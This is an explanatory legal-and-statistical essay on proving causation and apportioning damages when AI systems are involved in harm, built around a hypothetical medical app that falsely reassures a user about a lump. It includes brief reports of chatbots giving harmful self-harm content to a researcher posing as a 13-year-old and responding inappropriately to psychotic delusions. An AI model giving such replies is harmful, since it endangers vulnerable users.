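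Other judges drew the limits less tightly. In *Sienkiewicz* the courts held an employer liable although its asbestos had added only 18% to the victim's exposure from the ordinary air. The exception has also spread beyond mesothelioma. In the case that led to *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2016), a judge applied it to a lung cancer victim's claim against six employers and made each pay in proportion to the risk it had added. California has a similar rule for asbestos-related cancers. The Supreme Court of California asks whether exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in contributing to the risk, and does not require proof that the product's fibres started the disease.

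Harms involving AI could resemble either *Wilsher* or *Fairchild*. Suppose a dosing program gives a hospital patient too much of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient also had a severe infection and very low blood pressure, either of which can cause kidney failure. If the experts can't say which was responsible, the case looks like *Wilsher* and the patient loses. Suppose instead that three companies' AI assistants each carelessly publish the same customer's passport scan, and a thief uses a copy. The thief's copy must have come from one of these careless companies, so this case is much closer to *Fairchild*. An English court might still refuse to apply an exception designed for asbestos cases to stolen data.

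The family in the missed-lump case would probably like to rely on increased risk, since all three examiners agree that the delay made death more likely, but that argument is unlikely to succeed in English law. *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006) records that the House of Lords had already narrowly refused, in *Gregg v Scott*, to extend liability for increased risk to medical negligence as a whole. Some courts elsewhere compensate the lost chance itself, but to win in England the family would need a judge to prefer examiner A's opinion.

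### What formal definitions add

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to state these rules exactly enough for a machine to apply. They usually begin with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each one depends on the others. A very simple model of the missed-lump case has three variables, each set to 1 for yes or 0 for no. F is false reassurance from the app, P is prompt treatment and D is death.

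P = 1 − F

D = 1 − P

In the actual case, F is 1, so P is 0 and D is 1. To test whether the false reassurance was a but-for cause, the examiner sets F to 0 and recalculates. P becomes 1 and D becomes 0, so the user lives.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adopts a version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause that lets the examiner hold other facts as they really were while changing the suspected cause. When one freezer command arrived a second before the other, the later command in fact did nothing. If the examiner removes the early command and keeps the later one ineffective, the freezer stays on, so the early command was a cause. When both commands arrive together, neither passes this test alone, but the pair does, and each counts as part of a cause. A further condition excludes irrelevant events from such groups.

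The formal definitions sometimes give different answers. Beckers adapts an example in which one person loads a gun for a colleague, who never fires it. A third person shoots a prisoner with a different gun, but would have held back if the colleague had fired. Loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the prisoner's death under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but not under the NESS test or Beckers's own version.

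Beckers and colleagues also define harm. An act harms someone if it leaves them below some default level of well-being, and if choosing it over an alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The default distinguishes harming people from merely failing to help them. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where nobody tips, even though the causal structure is the same in both cases.

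Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary vehicle with 8 seconds to spare. The car's rules allow its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is hurt. The manufacturer's model includes two options, hitting the fence or hitting the vehicle, and the second would have injured Bob more seriously. On that model the car harmed him, but not in the stricter sense that also requires the alternative to have been no worse for him. Bob adds a third option, insisting that he could have swerved and escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. On his model the car harmed him in the strict sense too. Beckers and colleagues write that their analysis is meant to show exactly where this conflict lies, not to resolve it.

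Beckers and colleagues discuss a dispute much like the missed-lump case. A program overlooks an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides accept that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the program is the best policy overall, and that the death can fairly be compared only with other outcomes under that policy. The family compares the death with the outcome a human would have achieved. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and leave open which default to use.

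Examiners who disagree about the medicine will write different equations. Examiner C, who thinks the user would probably have died however early treatment began, would replace the second equation with D = 1. Setting F to 0 then doesn't change D, so the app is not a cause of the death. The definition can be applied equally well with either equation, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between A and C about the tumour.

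## Estimating the probability that the system caused one person's harm

The survival figures from examiners A, B and C in the missed-lump case are enough to calculate the probability of causation. This is the chance that a harm that occurred would not have occurred without the suspected cause.

Take examiner A's figures and imagine 100 people with the same tumour. After a nine-month delay, 80 of them die. With prompt treatment, only 20 would have died. If those 20 are among the 80, the delay made the difference for the other 60. Someone who died after the delay therefore had a 60 in 80 chance, or 75%, of being a person whom prompt treatment would have saved. In general:

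probability of causation = (risk with the cause − risk without it) / risk with the cause

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, usually write this as 1 − 1/relative risk, where the relative risk is the risk with the cause divided by the risk without it. For examiner A, the relative risk is 80/20, or 4, and 1 − 1/4 is again 75%.

Because the user died, the calculation should exclude the 20 people in 100 who survive the delay. Subtracting one survival rate from the other gives 60%, which would instead be the right figure for a patient whose fate was still unknown.

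| Examiner | Risk of death after the delay | Risk of death with prompt treatment | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 4 | 75% |
| B | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 31.25% |
| C | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 6.25% |

When a cause doubles a risk, half the people harmed would have been harmed anyway, so the probability of causation is 50%. A civil claimant must show a probability above 50%, so lawyers often ask whether the risk more than doubled. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disease that some people developed after swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above two would satisfy the claimant's burden of proof. By that standard, the family wins on A's figures but loses on B's or C's, unless the court compensates for a lost chance.

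### Why the formula can give too low a figure

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that this calculation can understate the true probability. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) called equating the result with the true probability one of the most common errors experts make, and wrote that the error had entered precedents and legislation.

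Their objection concerns harms that would have happened anyway, but later. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count something as a cause if, without it, the harm would have come later or not at all. A study that counts how many people died by a certain date misses deaths that the cause only brought forward. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins. In each pair, one twin is exposed to something harmful, and the other shows what would have happened without it. Both twins in the first pair die during the study, but the exposed twin dies sooner. Both twins in the second pair outlive the study. One of the two exposed twins and one of the two unexposed twins have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

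Examiner C's figures could also understate the probability that the delay contributed to the death. Suppose they count deaths within five years. Of every 80 people who died after the delay, C thinks 75 would have died within five years even with prompt treatment. If the delay brought death forward for 40 of those 75, it contributed to those 40 deaths as well as the other 5. That is 45 of the 80 deaths, or 56.25% instead of 6.25%. The family would then have shown that the delay probably shortened the user's life, but not that prompt treatment would have cured the user. An examiner who writes only "the delay probably did not cause the death" does not tell the reader whether it probably shortened the user's life. Working out how many deaths came early is difficult because, according to Höfler, it requires a biological model of how the disease progresses, and such models are rarely available.

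The formula can also give too low a probability when the same thing harms some people and protects others. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, imagine a large trial in which 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. The formula gives a 60% chance that the aspirin was responsible, but it assumes that everyone who would have recovered without aspirin also recovers with it. If aspirin kept those 12 people in 100 from recovering, all 30 recoveries were due to the aspirin and the probability is 100%. The trial cannot show which is true, because nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it, so it supports only a range from 60% to 100%.

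On the same reasoning, A's range is 75% to 100%, B's is 31.25% to 56.25%, and C's is 6.25% to 31.25%. B's range extends above one half, but its top is far-fetched because it assumes that prompt treatment would have killed everyone who survived the delay. An examiner can reasonably assume that earlier cancer treatment almost never kills someone who would have survived a delay. If it never does, the formula is exact, leaving aside hastened deaths. Dawid and colleagues warn that this assumption is strong and that no data could confirm it. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, have since proved exactly how narrow such ranges can get without further assumptions, including for causes with several levels, such as different doses.

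If the relative risk is below two, we can't be sure that the probability of causation is above one half, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), but it still could be. The claimant may therefore lose, but an examiner should not describe the loss as proof that something else caused the harm.

The formula is more helpful when the relative risk is high, because it then gives a high minimum probability. South Korea's Supreme Court held that statistics on smoking could not establish the cause of one smoker's lung cancer while other causes were possible. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, replied that the court confused proving something probable with proving it certain. If smokers are 20 times as likely to get lung cancer as non-smokers, then about one in 20 smokers with the disease would have got it anyway. For a typical smoker with lung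 cancer, the probability that smoking was a cause is therefore at least 95%.

### Whether anyone would have acted on a better answer

Examiner A's 75% is the probability that the delay caused the death. To connect the death to the app, someone also has to estimate whether a correct warning would have led to prompt care. Suppose the chance of that was 70%. Of 100 users who received the warning, 70 would get prompt treatment and 14 of them would die. The other 30 would wait as before, and 24 of them would die. That makes 38 deaths instead of 80, so the probability that the app's wrong answer caused the death is (80 − 38)/80, or 52.5%. Multiplying gives the same result:

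75% × 70% = 52.5%

If the chance of prompt care was only 60%, the figure falls to 45% and the family loses. The break-even point is two thirds, because two thirds of 75% is 50%. The family would lose on B's or C's figures even if the user had been certain to seek prompt care.

So the case could depend on the user's habits, even if the court accepts everything examiner A says about the tumour. The developer would point out that the user skipped a follow-up visit, and the family could reply that the user skipped it because the app had said the lump was harmless. The user's record of keeping earlier appointments might be better evidence, as might the proportion of people with a similar warning who see a doctor within a week. The estimate also has to include what the doctor would have done. For example, if there was an 80% chance that the user would have gone to the doctor, and an 87.5% chance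 that the doctor would then have examined the lump and referred the user promptly, the chance of both is 70%.

Multiplying the probabilities is reliable only if the links are unrelated. If people who respond quickly to warnings also tend to have more treatable tumours, perhaps because they noticed the lump earlier, 52.5% is too low.

The 52.5% figure also applies only if the complaint is about the wrong answer itself. If the complaint is that the developer left out a safeguard, another link is whether the safeguard would have prevented the wrong answer. The re-runs suggested that it would have prevented about eleven in twelve of the harmful answers, which lowers the figure to about 48%. All three links are more likely than not, at 92%, 70% and 75%, but the chance that all of them hold is slightly below one half. A judge who settled each link separately and then treated it as certain would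 find for the family, while one who multiplied the probabilities would find for the developer. An examiner can help by reporting the probability of each link as well as the product, so that the court can see how its choice of method affects the result.

### INFERENCE, a method for building the estimate

In a real case, unlike the invented one, the examiner has to find the figures. Meilia, Zeegers and Freeman, who reviewed forensic practice and found that methods varied widely, propose a standard procedure in *INFERENCE* (2020). It is intended for cases with several competing causes. Their example is a newborn's brain injury with three possible causes: the placenta had separated early, the mother had an infection, and the baby's heart rate was abnormal.

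*Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* (2021) applied the procedure to a lawsuit. Mrs D, a 69-year-old woman, had a growth removed from her mouth at an oral surgery practice and later developed bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the lining of the heart. State inspectors found several breaches of infection-control guidelines at the practice and identified 14 patients with endocarditis from the same bacterium. The defence argued that most such infections are unrelated to dentistry and that hers could have arisen by chance. The analysis had four steps.

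1. Define the question as a comparison. How likely was Mrs D to get endocarditis as a patient of this practice, and how likely over the same period if she had not been one?
2. Collect the facts of the case. She woke with a fever 20 days after the operation, although doctors did not diagnose endocarditis for more than four months. She had no known special risk, such as a heart defect or injected drug use.
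3. Define the harm, the suspected cause, the competing causes and the time between the suspected cause and the first symptoms, which was 20 days.
4. Check that each cause is medically plausible, then compare the risks. Of the practice's 3,756 patients, 14 fell ill, which is 1 in 268. Among American women aged 60 or over, the risk from all causes was 1 in 51,020 a year, or 1 in 931,115 over 20 days.

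The first risk is about 3,474 times the second, and the formula turns that into a probability above 99.9%.

However, the two risks cover different periods. The national figure covers 20 days, but the 14 patients' symptoms began up to 73 days after surgery, and only seven patients are known to have fallen ill within 20 days. If only those seven are counted, the ratio falls by half to about 1,735, and the probability is still above 99.9%.

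The baseline is a more serious problem. Mrs D complained of poor hygiene, but the calculation compares having the surgery with not having it. Even careful oral surgery can let bacteria into the blood, so the 99.9% is the probability that the operation caused her infection, not that the poor hygiene did. Suppose careful surgery would have infected one patient in 10,000 (an invented figure). The ratio would then be about 37 and the probability about 97%. Mrs D would still win comfortably, but in a less extreme outbreak the wrong baseline could change the outcome.

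Meilia and colleagues say that without a calculation the court would have had to choose between well-qualified experts who contradicted each other. That was a fair point in that case, where one side said only that chance was possible and gave no probability. A calculation would not help much in the missed-lump case, where all three examiners could follow the procedure faithfully and still arrive at 75%, 31.25% and 6.25%.

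### From group statistics to one claimant

Mrs D's risk was so far above normal that it hardly mattered which women the examiners compared her with. The comparison group mattered much more in *Alexander v HCA International*, which the High Court in London decided in 2026. Andrew Alexander developed severe inflammation of the pancreas after a procedure to remove a stone from his bile duct. His consultant had intended to reduce the risk of this inflammation with a suppository of diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug, but never prescribed it.

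According to Ruck Keene, in *Scientifically uncertain*, the crucial issue was whether the drug was likely to have reduced the risk by more than 50%. This is the doubled-risk test applied to an omission. If a drug reduces a risk by 62%, then of every 100 patients who fall ill without it, about 62 would have stayed well with it.

The two sides disagreed about which studies to use. Broad analyses combined several anti-inflammatory drugs and included ineffective ways of giving them, such as tablets. The judge instead relied on the studies of rectal diclofenac, following Lord Nicholls's earlier remark that the value of statistics depends on how closely the people in them resemble the claimant. Solicitors Journal's *Alexander v HCA International* reports that these studies consistently found a relative risk below 0.5, and puts the reduction in risk at more than 62%. The judge found that the drug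 would probably have prevented the illness, and awarded the £550,000 the parties had agreed the claim was worth.

Dawid and colleagues use an example to show why the choice of group matters. A treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability that it caused a treated patient's recovery is at least 50%. But the patients are of two equally common types, and the treatment raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60% in the first type and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the second. The probability is therefore at least 80% for a recovered patient of the first type, while the data establish no minimum above zero for one of the second type.

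Smaller groups also produce less reliable figures, an objection the defendants raised in *Alexander*. The consultant's expert argued that only a finding at the 95% confidence level could satisfy the balance of probabilities. The judge rightly disagreed, because a confidence level describes how well a study guards against chance, whereas the legal standard concerns what probably happened to one patient. Still, an estimated reduction of 62% deserves less trust if chance could easily have raised it from 40%. Ruck Keene thinks courts may return to this point.

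Another High Court judge, Mr Justice Kimblin, had been more cautious earlier in 2026 in *LXLP v St George's University Hospitals*, a case about antibiotics to prevent an infection in pregnancy. He called risk ratios "a tool and not an answer", since figures from other patients cannot show whether this claimant would have followed the trend. Coates-Walker (2026), in *LXLP*, takes the case as a warning against treating medical literature as decisive. The two judgments are compatible. Group figures are a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about a person, and an examiner should move away from them when the claimant's own records give a reason to.

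Experts sometimes choose the wrong statistic. In *Hakmi v East & North Hertfordshire NHS Trust* (2025), a stroke patient's expert relied on an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Clyde & Co's *What are the odds?* (2025) describes the example the defence put to him. If 33 patients in 100 do well with a clot-dissolving drug and 23 in 100 do well without it, the odds of doing well are about 65% higher with the drug. But 77 patients do badly without the drug and 67 with it, so treatment would have helped only about 10 of those 77, or 13%. The expert conceded that an odds ratio is not a probability.

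In claims over toxic substances, American courts often require proof that the substance can cause the disease (general causation) and that it caused this person's disease (specific causation). Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025), written by a law firm for manufacturers, describes two rulings by a federal appeals court on workers who cleaned up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *Ruffin v. BP*, a worker with prostate cancer lost on general causation because his expert did not identify any chemical in his exposure that could cause that disease. The court did not require an exact harmful dose and said that population studies could show a harmful level of exposure instead. In *Williams v. BP*, the court excluded the experts' opinions on what had caused one worker's long-term sinus inflammation. The claim failed on specific causation, so the court saw no need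 to consider general causation.

### What studies of chatbot users can support

A court that applied the same rule to a claim that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) would want evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis. An examiner would also need a relative risk to estimate the probability that the chatbot caused it in that person's case. Recent studies of chatbot users offer some support for the idea that chatbots can cause psychosis, but they do not provide a relative risk.

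The largest study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that psychosis linked to AI was rare overall. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of these cases were in people having their first episode of psychosis.

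*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes a similar search by a Danish team. According to the news site PsyPost, the team searched for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. It found 181 notes about 126 patients, 38 of whom had possibly come to harm. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Mentions rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to staff paying more attention. He also expects that many cases were never recorded in the notes.

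Neither search can produce a relative risk. That would require comparing the rate of psychosis in chatbot users with the rate in non-users, and a patient whose notes do not mention a chatbot may still have used one every day. The studies are better evidence that the problem deserves investigation and that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable.

Surveys record who uses chatbots, but they usually question people only once. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), one such survey of young adults, found that those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner, with odds ratios from 1.76 to 3.08. Some of these ratios are above two, but they compare how people at high and low risk use chatbots, not how often users and non-users become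 ill. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 young Americans surveyed had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and that this use was linked to more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Chatbots may have made some of these people worse, but anxious people also have more reason to seek support.

For self-harm, much of the evidence concerns what chatbots say. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time. A researcher on a study of replies to psychotic delusions told PsyPost that the free version of ChatGPT was about 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately to psychotic content, and the paid version about 8 times. Putting 26 into the formula would give a meaningless 96%, because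 the figure measures bad replies, not how many people became ill. Such tests do help to show that a product was defective.

A usable relative risk would require researchers to follow similar people over time and count new cases of illness in the same way for everyone. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary from November 2026, calls for independent research of this kind. Comparing users with non-users would still measure risk only against the "no chatbot" baseline, while most claimants complain about a flaw in the chatbot. A developer could better estimate the effect of such a flaw by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and comparing how many in each half came to harm. The developer would need a great many users, because these harms are rare, and access to health records that it does not normally hold.

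Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support, mostly alongside other help and not in place of it. This is weak evidence about whether chatbots delay care for adults with lumps. But the family in the missed-lump case depends less on this kind of research than someone whose psychosis followed months of conversation with a chatbot does. Ordinary cancer studies can estimate how a nine-month delay affects survival, whatever caused the delay, but no medical study has measured how the user and the doctor would likely have behaved.

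## Loss of chance and other rules that pay in proportion to probability

Examiner B thinks the nine-month delay in the missed-lump case cut the user's chance of survival from 45% to 20%. An English court would award the family nothing on those figures. English judges decide what happened in the past on the balance of probabilities, and then treat whatever was more likely than not as certain. Under what lawyers call the all-or-nothing rule, a claimant receives full damages for a 51% case but none for a 49% case.

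Some other courts award part of the damages instead. Most of them use a rule called loss of chance, which treats a reduced chance of a good outcome as a loss that the wrongdoer must pay for. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) traces the rule in English-speaking countries to *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a case about a beauty contest. Fifty finalists were competing for twelve places in a chorus line, and the organiser failed to tell one finalist in time for her to take part. Nobody could say whether she would have won, so the court awarded her damages for the lost chance, which it put at 25%.

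### Why English courts refuse in medical cases

English courts have not allowed patients to make the same argument. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell from a tree, and hospital staff took five days to diagnose his hip injury. He became permanently disabled. The trial judge found that correct treatment would have given him a 25% chance of a good recovery, and awarded £11,500, a quarter of full damages.

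The House of Lords overturned the award. By the time the boy reached hospital, the fall had either left enough blood vessels intact to keep the bone alive or it had not. On the trial judge's figures, too few vessels had probably survived, so in law the fall was the only cause of the disability. On this view, the 25% measured the doctors' ignorance rather than a chance the boy had. In *Chaplin*, by contrast, the winners had not yet been chosen when the organiser made his mistake.

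A growing cancer fits that reasoning less well, since some of what decides the outcome may happen during the delay. The House of Lords considered one in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), which closely resembles the missed-lump case. A doctor told Mr Gregg that a lump was harmless fatty tissue. It was a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years fell from 42% to 25%. Because that chance had been below one half from the start, he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have saved him, and he lost by three votes to two.

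Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, said that Mr Gregg was asking for the rule the court had rejected in *Wilsher*, the case of the premature baby with five possible causes of blindness. He thought that awarding damages for harm a defendant had only possibly caused would be such a large change, with such consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, that only Parliament should make it. Mr Gregg was also still alive, which weakened his claim.

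Lord Nicholls dissented. He argued that the law should provide a remedy when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's prospects, because the doctor's duty is to give patients the best prospects available, whether good or poor. He pointed out that when negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery from 60% to 40%, the patient can obtain compensation, but when it reduces the chance from 40% to nothing, the patient gets none.

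The contrast is stranger than Lord Nicholls made it sound, because the patient with the stronger evidence of causation receives no compensation. Suppose neither patient recovers. The first patient's risk of a bad outcome rose from 40% to 60%, so the probability that negligence made the difference is 20 in 60, or 33%. The second patient's risk rose from 60% to 100%, so the probability is 40 in 100, or 40%.

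In his dissent, Lord Nicholls would have awarded damages for a lost chance only where medical knowledge could not establish what would have happened. If the uncertainty came solely from disagreement between witnesses, he thought the judge should resolve it in the usual way. So even if he had persuaded one more colleague, a judge in the missed-lump case would still have to settle the conflict between examiners A, B and C before valuing the lost chance.

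### Courts that pay for the chance

The Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim of this kind in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983). A late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. According to the leading opinion, refusing the claim would give doctors and hospitals "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance was below one half. Later courts have mostly followed a separate opinion, according to *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (Simons, 2023). Under that opinion, the family would receive 14% of full damages, because the patient's chance of survival fell by 14 percentage points.

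Massachusetts adopted the rule in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer had cut the patient's chance of survival from 37.5% to between 0% and 5%. The state's highest court responded to the objection that the rule relies on guesswork by noting that doctors use survival statistics to choose treatments. *Doull v. Foster* (2021), which dropped the substantial factor test, overruled *Matsuyama* only on other grounds. *The “Loss of Chance” Rule in the Various States* sets out the usual calculation, in which the jury decides what full damages would be and multiplies them by the difference between the patient's chance of survival just before the mistake and the chance that remained after it.

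Loss of chance and the substantial factor test are alternative ways of helping the same patients. In *Cahoon v. Cummings* (2000), an Indiana judge had told the jury to hold the doctors liable if their failure to diagnose oesophageal cancer was a substantial factor in the patient's death. The Supreme Court of Indiana objected that this would make doctors pay for the disease as well as for their mistake. It ordered a new trial, with damages limited to the increase in risk. In 2020, Hawaii's highest court instead declined to adopt loss of chance because its existing substantial factor test could deal with such cases.

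Pressman cites a 2015 survey that found 24 American states had adopted some version of the rule and 17 had rejected it. The others had put off the question or not yet faced it. Courts in North Carolina and Maryland have since declined to adopt it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada said that Canadian tort law on the question was unsettled.

In *Philp v Ryan* (2004), Ireland's Supreme Court compensated a patient for a lost chance that nobody had quantified. A hospital doctor had treated David Philp for an inflamed prostate when he had prostate cancer, which delayed his cancer treatment by eight months. Nobody gave evidence of what his chances had been at the start, and his own expert said it was not clear that the delay had done any harm. The court still increased his damages from €45,000 to €100,000. Most of the increase was for distress, and €5,000 was for the possible loss of a longer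 life. Mr Justice Fennelly noted that courts already compensate injured people for a 15% risk of developing arthritis later, and saw no reason to treat a lost opportunity for treatment differently. But the person who may get arthritis has already proved that the defendant injured the joint, which weakens the comparison. An award for a lost chance is also arbitrary when nobody has estimated the chance, as with the €5,000 here.

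### What the family would receive

The table applies the rules to the missed-lump case, where full damages are $1,000,000. It assumes for now that a correct answer from the app would certainly have led to prompt treatment.

| Rule | Examiner A's figures | Examiner B's figures | Examiner C's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Subtracting the chances of survival | $600,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
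| Paying the probability of causation | $750,000 | $312,500 | $62,500 |
| Usual practice in American states that accept loss of chance | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The last row combines two rules. Simons reports that American courts almost always award full damages when causation is more likely than not, and use subtraction only for claimants who fall short of that standard.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the disagreement between A and B changes the award by $1,000,000, while the disagreement between B and C doesn't affect it. An examiner's exact figure matters only near the threshold, here a 60% chance of survival with prompt treatment. Suppose one examiner says 61% and another says 59%. They hardly disagree, and no study of cancer survival could show which of them was right. Yet the family receives $1,000,000 on the first opinion and nothing on the second. Subtraction reduces that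 gap to $20,000, and paying the probability of causation reduces it to $25,000. Under the American mixture, the award still drops from $1,000,000 to $390,000.

Partial awards also give the parties a reason to keep litigating cases that would otherwise be over. If a court applied the all-or-nothing rule and had already rejected A's opinion, neither side would have reason to pay experts to argue about whether B or C was right. Under subtraction, the choice between B and C changes the award by $200,000. Each percentage point of survival is worth $10,000, so an examiner who rounds 43% up to 45% changes the award by $20,000.

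### Whether to subtract or divide

Simons accepts that courts should award partial damages but thinks most of them calculate the amount wrongly. He imagines a doctor whose careless delay raises a patient's risk of dying from 30% to 45%. Most courts that accept loss of chance would subtract 30 from 45 and award 15% of full damages, or $150,000 if full damages were $1,000,000. Simons would instead divide the added risk by the total risk, which gives the probability of causation. That is 15/45, or one third, so the family would receive about $333,333.

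To support this, he supposes that the doctor makes the same mistake with 100 patients. Thirty of them die who would have died anyway, 15 die because of the delay, and 55 survive. Damages for the 15 deaths caused by the delay come to $15 million. All 45 bereaved families sue, since nobody can tell which 15 deaths the doctor caused. If each family receives $150,000, the doctor pays $6.75 million, less than half of the harm. If each receives $333,333, the doctor pays the full $15 million.

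Subtraction wrongly counts the 55 survivors, although this patient died. It also produces the same award for a mistake that raises the risk of death from 10% to 35% as for one that raises it from 50% to 75%, because both add 25 points. But the first mistake probably caused the death (25/35, or 71%), while the second probably did not (25/75, or 33%).

When a mistake destroys the patient's chance completely, the two methods give the same answer, and Simons suspects that this is how the error spread. The law professor Joseph King wrote the article that most influenced the courts, and his example was a heart patient whose 40% chance fell to zero. Judges then applied the same subtraction to patients who still had some chance left. Simons found no case in which a court explicitly compared the two methods.

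Courts that use subtraction can justify it on the theory that the injury is the lost chance, not the death. The patient then suffered the injury on the day of the mistake, when nobody knew who would survive. Judges can also say that they have kept the ordinary standard of proof, because the claimant can show that the doctor probably reduced the chance. The American Law Institute has sided with these courts. Its members approved a new volume on medical malpractice in May 2024, according to its *Torts* (2024). Pressman reports that drafts of this volume treat the lost chance as the injury, and that a companion draft on remedies adopts subtraction because it matches how courts have understood the injury.

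If the theory were right, though, the 55 survivors should be able to sue as well, since each of them lost the same 15 points. So should every pedestrian whom a speeding driver narrowly misses. Very few courts would allow such claims, which suggests that they are really compensating people for a death that the defendant may have caused. Simons thinks they should admit this and call the rule a limited exception to the usual standard of proof. He accepts subtraction only where the patient, like Mr Gregg, is still alive and may or may not die of the disease. The user in the missed-lump case is dead, so a court that pays in proportion should use the higher figures in the table.

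### French and Chinese versions

French courts have compensated people for a lost chance (*perte de chance*) since 1889, in medical and other cases. Kadner Graziano's *Loss of a Chance in European Private Law* (2008) explains that they treat the chance as a loss separate from the advantage it might have brought, and award damages according to its size. Under that approach, the boy in *Hotson* would probably have kept his 25% award. Courts elsewhere in Europe have made similar awards. In 1999, a Lisbon court awarded €2,500 for the loss of a 25% chance of recovering a €10,000 debt. German and Swiss courts did not pay for lost chances when Kadner Graziano wrote. He favoured partial damages, but like Simons he wanted courts to base them on the probability of causation rather than treat the chance as a new kind of damage.

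Chinese courts divide responsibility for medical injuries according to "causative potency", meaning how strongly the care contributed to the harm. A 2017 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court lets experts grade the care as the full cause, the main cause, an equal cause, a secondary cause, a minor cause, or no cause.

A grade such as "secondary cause" can hide what an expert is unsure about. It might mean that the care certainly did some of the damage, as the dust from the faulty machines did in *Bonnington*, or that the care probably did no damage but may have done all of it. Examiner B's opinion is of the second kind, because the delay either caused the user's death or made no difference to whether the user survived. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* (Hu, 2026) proposes applying a rule based on probability to uncertain factual causation and using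 causative potency to set the share of legal responsibility.

Grades require less precision from an expert than percentages do. Examiner A would presumably call the delay the main cause, B a secondary cause and C a minor one, and none of them would have to defend a figure of 31.25%. But two experts with quite different probabilities in mind could both write "secondary" and appear to agree.

### What the user and the doctor would have done

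The awards in the table assume that a correct answer from the app would have led to prompt treatment. English law has a rule for uncertainty about how people would have behaved, although judges developed it for financial losses. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company bought a business after its solicitors failed to warn it that the contract no longer included an important protection. With better advice, the company might have asked the seller to restore the protection, and the seller might have agreed.

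The Court of Appeal treated these two uncertainties differently. The company had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have tried to renegotiate. It then had to prove only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and the court would value that chance. Proof of a claimant's own hypothetical conduct is therefore all or nothing, while uncertainty about what other people would have done reduces the award in proportion.

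Suppose a court applied this to the missed-lump case, in a claim against the developer, using the earlier estimates of an 80% chance that the user would go to the doctor and an 87.5% chance that the doctor would then act promptly. The user's conduct is part of the claimant's side of the case, so the court would treat the 80% as certain. The doctor is a third party, so the 87.5% would remain a chance. Under *Hotson*, the court would decide the medical question on the balance of probabilities, so it would also treat A's 75% as certain. The family would receive 87.5% of full damages, or $875,000.

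A court that multiplied all three probabilities would get 52.5%. It would award $525,000 under a proportional rule, or $1,000,000 if it applied the all-or-nothing rule to the product. The same facts and expert thus lead to three different awards.

The user's habits matter most under *Allied Maples*. If there was only a 45% chance that the user would have gone to the doctor, the family would get nothing, no matter how likely the doctor was to act or how treatable the tumour was. A fully proportional rule would give them about $295,000.

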